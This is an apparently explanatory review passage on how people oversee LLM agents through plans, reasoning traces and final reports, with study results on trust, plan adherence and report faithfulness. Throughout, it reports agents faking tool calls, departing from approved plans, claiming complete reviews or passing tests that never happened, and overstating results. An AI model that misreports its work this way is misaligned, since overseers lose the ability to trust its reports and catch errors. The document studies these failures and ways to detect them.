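The plan is written before the agent acts and explains what it will do, while the report is written afterwards and mostly explains what it did. Both can be checked against the log because, as *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) points out, the harness records the log and the agent doesn't write it. This check works only if the agent can't tamper with the log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts. METR, an organisation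 that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

### Plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can recognise a bad plan. Its 248 participants used an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The assistant wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both and some could do neither. All were asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

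Three of the six plans were flawed. The table covers the 63 people who could neither edit the plan nor intervene. Its third column is calculated from how often people's trust matched the quality of the plan.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
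| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of people trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a correct one. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always left one transaction out. A tutorial had covered this rule, but the plan was neatly organised and mentioned both transactions. He and colleagues think plans like this misled people because they looked plausible.

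A plan's quality also didn't reliably predict the outcome. The assistant usually paid the credit card bill correctly despite the flaw in its plan, so people who trusted that plan weren't unreasonable. The plan for Japan was correct, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

Letting people edit the plans helped in one task and hurt in another. Success in the currency task rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, but some people made it worse, and success fell from about 92% to 79%. Having people approve each action helped most with the trip to Japan, where success rose from 6% to 23% among those who could not edit the plan. Across all six tasks, the four groups succeeded 47% to 56% of the time, with no reliable difference between them. Taking part increased people's workload and lowered their confidence, but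 did not make them better at telling which plans to trust.

GPT-3.5-turbo is far weaker than current models, so these success rates are out of date. The finding about trust may stay relevant for longer, since a better model's flawed plans could be even harder to recognise.

### Giving people more ways to question a plan

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the code, proposes changes and waits for approval. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed 10 software practitioners about such plans. Six described reviewing them quickly, for example by skimming or limiting their reading time, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

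The researchers then built Waypoint, which marks the assumptions and decisions in a plan. Developers can reject them, comment on particular passages, edit the text or add tests that the result must pass. Sixteen people planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and the other with an ordinary plan mode.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
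| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 4.13 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |

Participants became more willing to let the agent proceed, and 15 of the 16 said after the study that Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. But their scores on a three-question quiz did not differ significantly between the two versions, though a study this small could miss a real difference.

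Felder and colleagues then had agents carry out all 32 plans and also build the features 16 times without a plan. Every version passed every test of the required behaviour, so these tests can't show whether reviewing a plan improved the software. The tests were also incomplete, since one version passed even though the agent had stopped after the server code and left out the planned web and mobile changes.

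### Does the agent follow its plan?

A classical planner's plan is the sequence of actions the agent will execute unless something unexpected happens, whereas a language model's plan is text that the model reads and can depart from unless the harness enforces it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans and then work freely on web, software and household tasks. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, 12% to 68% of runs completed all the planned steps in order, even though extra actions in between were allowed. Longer plans were usually followed less often. With Qwen3.6 on one set of web tasks, 59% of runs with four or five planned steps completed them in order, compared with 5% of runs with more than ten.

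Agents can also ignore a plan that someone else has given them. Most of the coding agents in *From Plan to Action* (2026) skipped reproducing the bug before fixing it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents in real coding sessions abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps.

Leaving a plan isn't always a mistake. The delivery robot, for example, is right to turn back at a locked door. In the real sessions, how far an agent departed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later changed its code. Oota and colleagues did get better results with harnesses that enforce a plan's structure, with success on the household tasks rising from 48% to 92%. But the best harness for those tasks tried several plans and kept the most promising run, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. The practical problem for someone approving a plan is that the agent may later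 do something they never approved.

### Reasoning written during the task

The agent's sentence about the timetable includes two claims that the owner can check by reading. The timetable shows whether the times are in UTC, and the log shows whether the agent converted them. Neither shows that the agent converted them *because* they were in UTC. To test that, the owner could rewrite the timetable in local time, run the agent again and see whether it still converts the times.

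Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), both cited by Smyth and colleagues, studied written reasoning that omits what drove a model's answer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that such research concerns single answers, while an agent's run contains many decisions. Arghal and colleagues found that probes decoded a model's next action more accurately once it had written its reasoning. This is evidence that the model's internal state changes as it writes, but not that the text gives the real reasons.

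People may not see an agent's full reasoning. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any recorded reasoning, and it was typically 40 characters long, which suggests that the tools had stored summaries.

Even accurate reasoning can be hard to use. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. The agent's display combined the plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. In the first study, one person read that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. In another task, the agent could not find the youth price for an aquarium, and in six runs it estimated the price. Only three of the six people noticed.

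The second study compared shorter displays that the researchers had made by hand, including a flowchart of the agent's steps and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart and 65% with the list. The tasks differed between displays, so the size of this gap is uncertain. People's comments suggest a reason for it. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a process can look reasonable and still include a mistake such as a misread price.

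For the third study, the researchers built a display around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. *AgentGUI* (2026) also reports a gain in speed, though on finding out what an agent did, which is a narrower task than judging whether it was right. With the *AgentGUI* display, eight people took an average of 90 seconds to answer a question about an agent's run, compared with 145 seconds with an existing display.

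### What final reports leave out

A useful report has to be much shorter than the log. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents typically took 59 actions and made four claims about them in the final report. The average report referred to 9.4% of the actions. The researchers also asked a language model to reconstruct from each report how many actions of each kind the agent had taken. Its reconstructions scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

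Another problem, besides the missing actions, was that the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. This would mislead readers about the changes they most need to hear about. When an agent had kept to its plan, its report tended to match the log. The measure is coarse, though, because it sorts everything into six types of action and most reports contain only a few claims.

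In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from the same collection of sessions against the agents' records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports and three or more in 13%. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". The developer's request was still unfinished, but the tests and the upload were real, which would have made the report convincing.

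Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. About 69% of them overstated what the work had achieved. The share may be lower among false claims in general, because users are more likely to notice that a feature doesn't work than that an agent has given a wrong explanation of a bug. Sorting out a case took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time.

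### Claiming to have read every file

Smyth and colleagues measured false reports in a controlled setting. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to report how they had scoped the review. Each set fitted within every model's reading limit. The researchers used a lenient test, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to it.

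Agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. The final reports of those incomplete reviews divided as follows:

| Final report | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

The first two groups make up about 55% of all runs. Among incomplete reviews, the share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that opened every file missed 32%. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates don't apply to all work.

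Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared reports by agents that build other agents with the record of what those agents had done. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure contradicted the record.

The companies that make these models recognise the problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about each model, include scores for "false completion claims". In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from its helper agents without verifying them. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours in its card for GPT-5.6. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to training that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It reported reducing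 them by giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models after that change, but their reports were still misleading in 93.6% of incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues think training may still reward the appearance of completion, but they did not test this.

### Checking a report automatically

Few people will compare every claim with a log of 59 actions. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program that uses the model GPT-6 Astra to make this comparison, guided by their list of common errors. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

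Another automatic check did much worse. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge claims that simple matching rules could not settle. In a sample of 99, the model marked 67% as supported by the log, while a person marked only 36%, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. The two tests used different models and different claims, so they can't be compared directly, but the verdicts of an automatic checker clearly need to be checked as well.

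An agent's claims about outcomes need particularly careful checking. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running them. The delivery robot's owner should therefore look in the log for the command that ran the tests and its result. Even if the tests passed, they might not cover an important case, such as a day when the caretaker locks the door early.

### When a language model explains another agent

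A language model can also explain another agent's behaviour. Because the model has no part in choosing that agent's actions, its explanation depends on the information it receives.

TalkToAgent, Kim and colleagues' system for matching users' questions to explanation methods, divides the work among five language-model roles. A coordinator interprets the question and chooses a tool, such as a simulation of the agent. If the tool needs new code, a coder writes it, an evaluator checks that it matches the request, and a debugger suggests fixes if the code fails. An explainer then describes the resulting chart in words.

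The numbers therefore come from calculations on the real agent, which gives the text a firmer basis than a general guess about what such agents do. The coordinator may still choose the wrong tool, or the simulator may be inaccurate. The explainer may also misread a correct chart, and the evaluator's job is to check code, not the final wording. Users see the chart next to the text, so those who can read it may notice an error.

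Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, used a simpler method that needs only observations of an agent's states and actions:

1. Train a decision tree to imitate the agent.
2. Follow the tree's yes-or-no rules from the current state to the action.
3. Turn those rules into text and give them to a language model, which writes the explanation and answers follow-up questions.

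They tested it on simulated rescue teams in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some teams dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them, while others explored every room first. Situations were hardest to explain when both strategies led to the same next action. The table shows how often the explanations identified the right strategy in these situations. Each figure is based on 20 explanations.

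| What the language model received | Team acts at once | Team explores first |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from the decision tree | 90% | 90% |
| Examples of the agent's states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| Only the current situation | 70% | 0% |

Without the rules, the model tended to predict that a team would act at once. It was often right about teams that did so, but only by coincidence. The decision tree used here, though, is only an approximate copy of the agent, like the one in Madumal and colleagues' method.

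People can't be relied on to notice when a language model makes something up. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in people's preferences between explanations with and without invented content, and observed that laypeople struggled to identify invented facts. People liked the explanations based on the decision tree at least as much as those written by a human expert, but this is weak evidence that the explanations were accurate, because invented content had so little effect on preferences.
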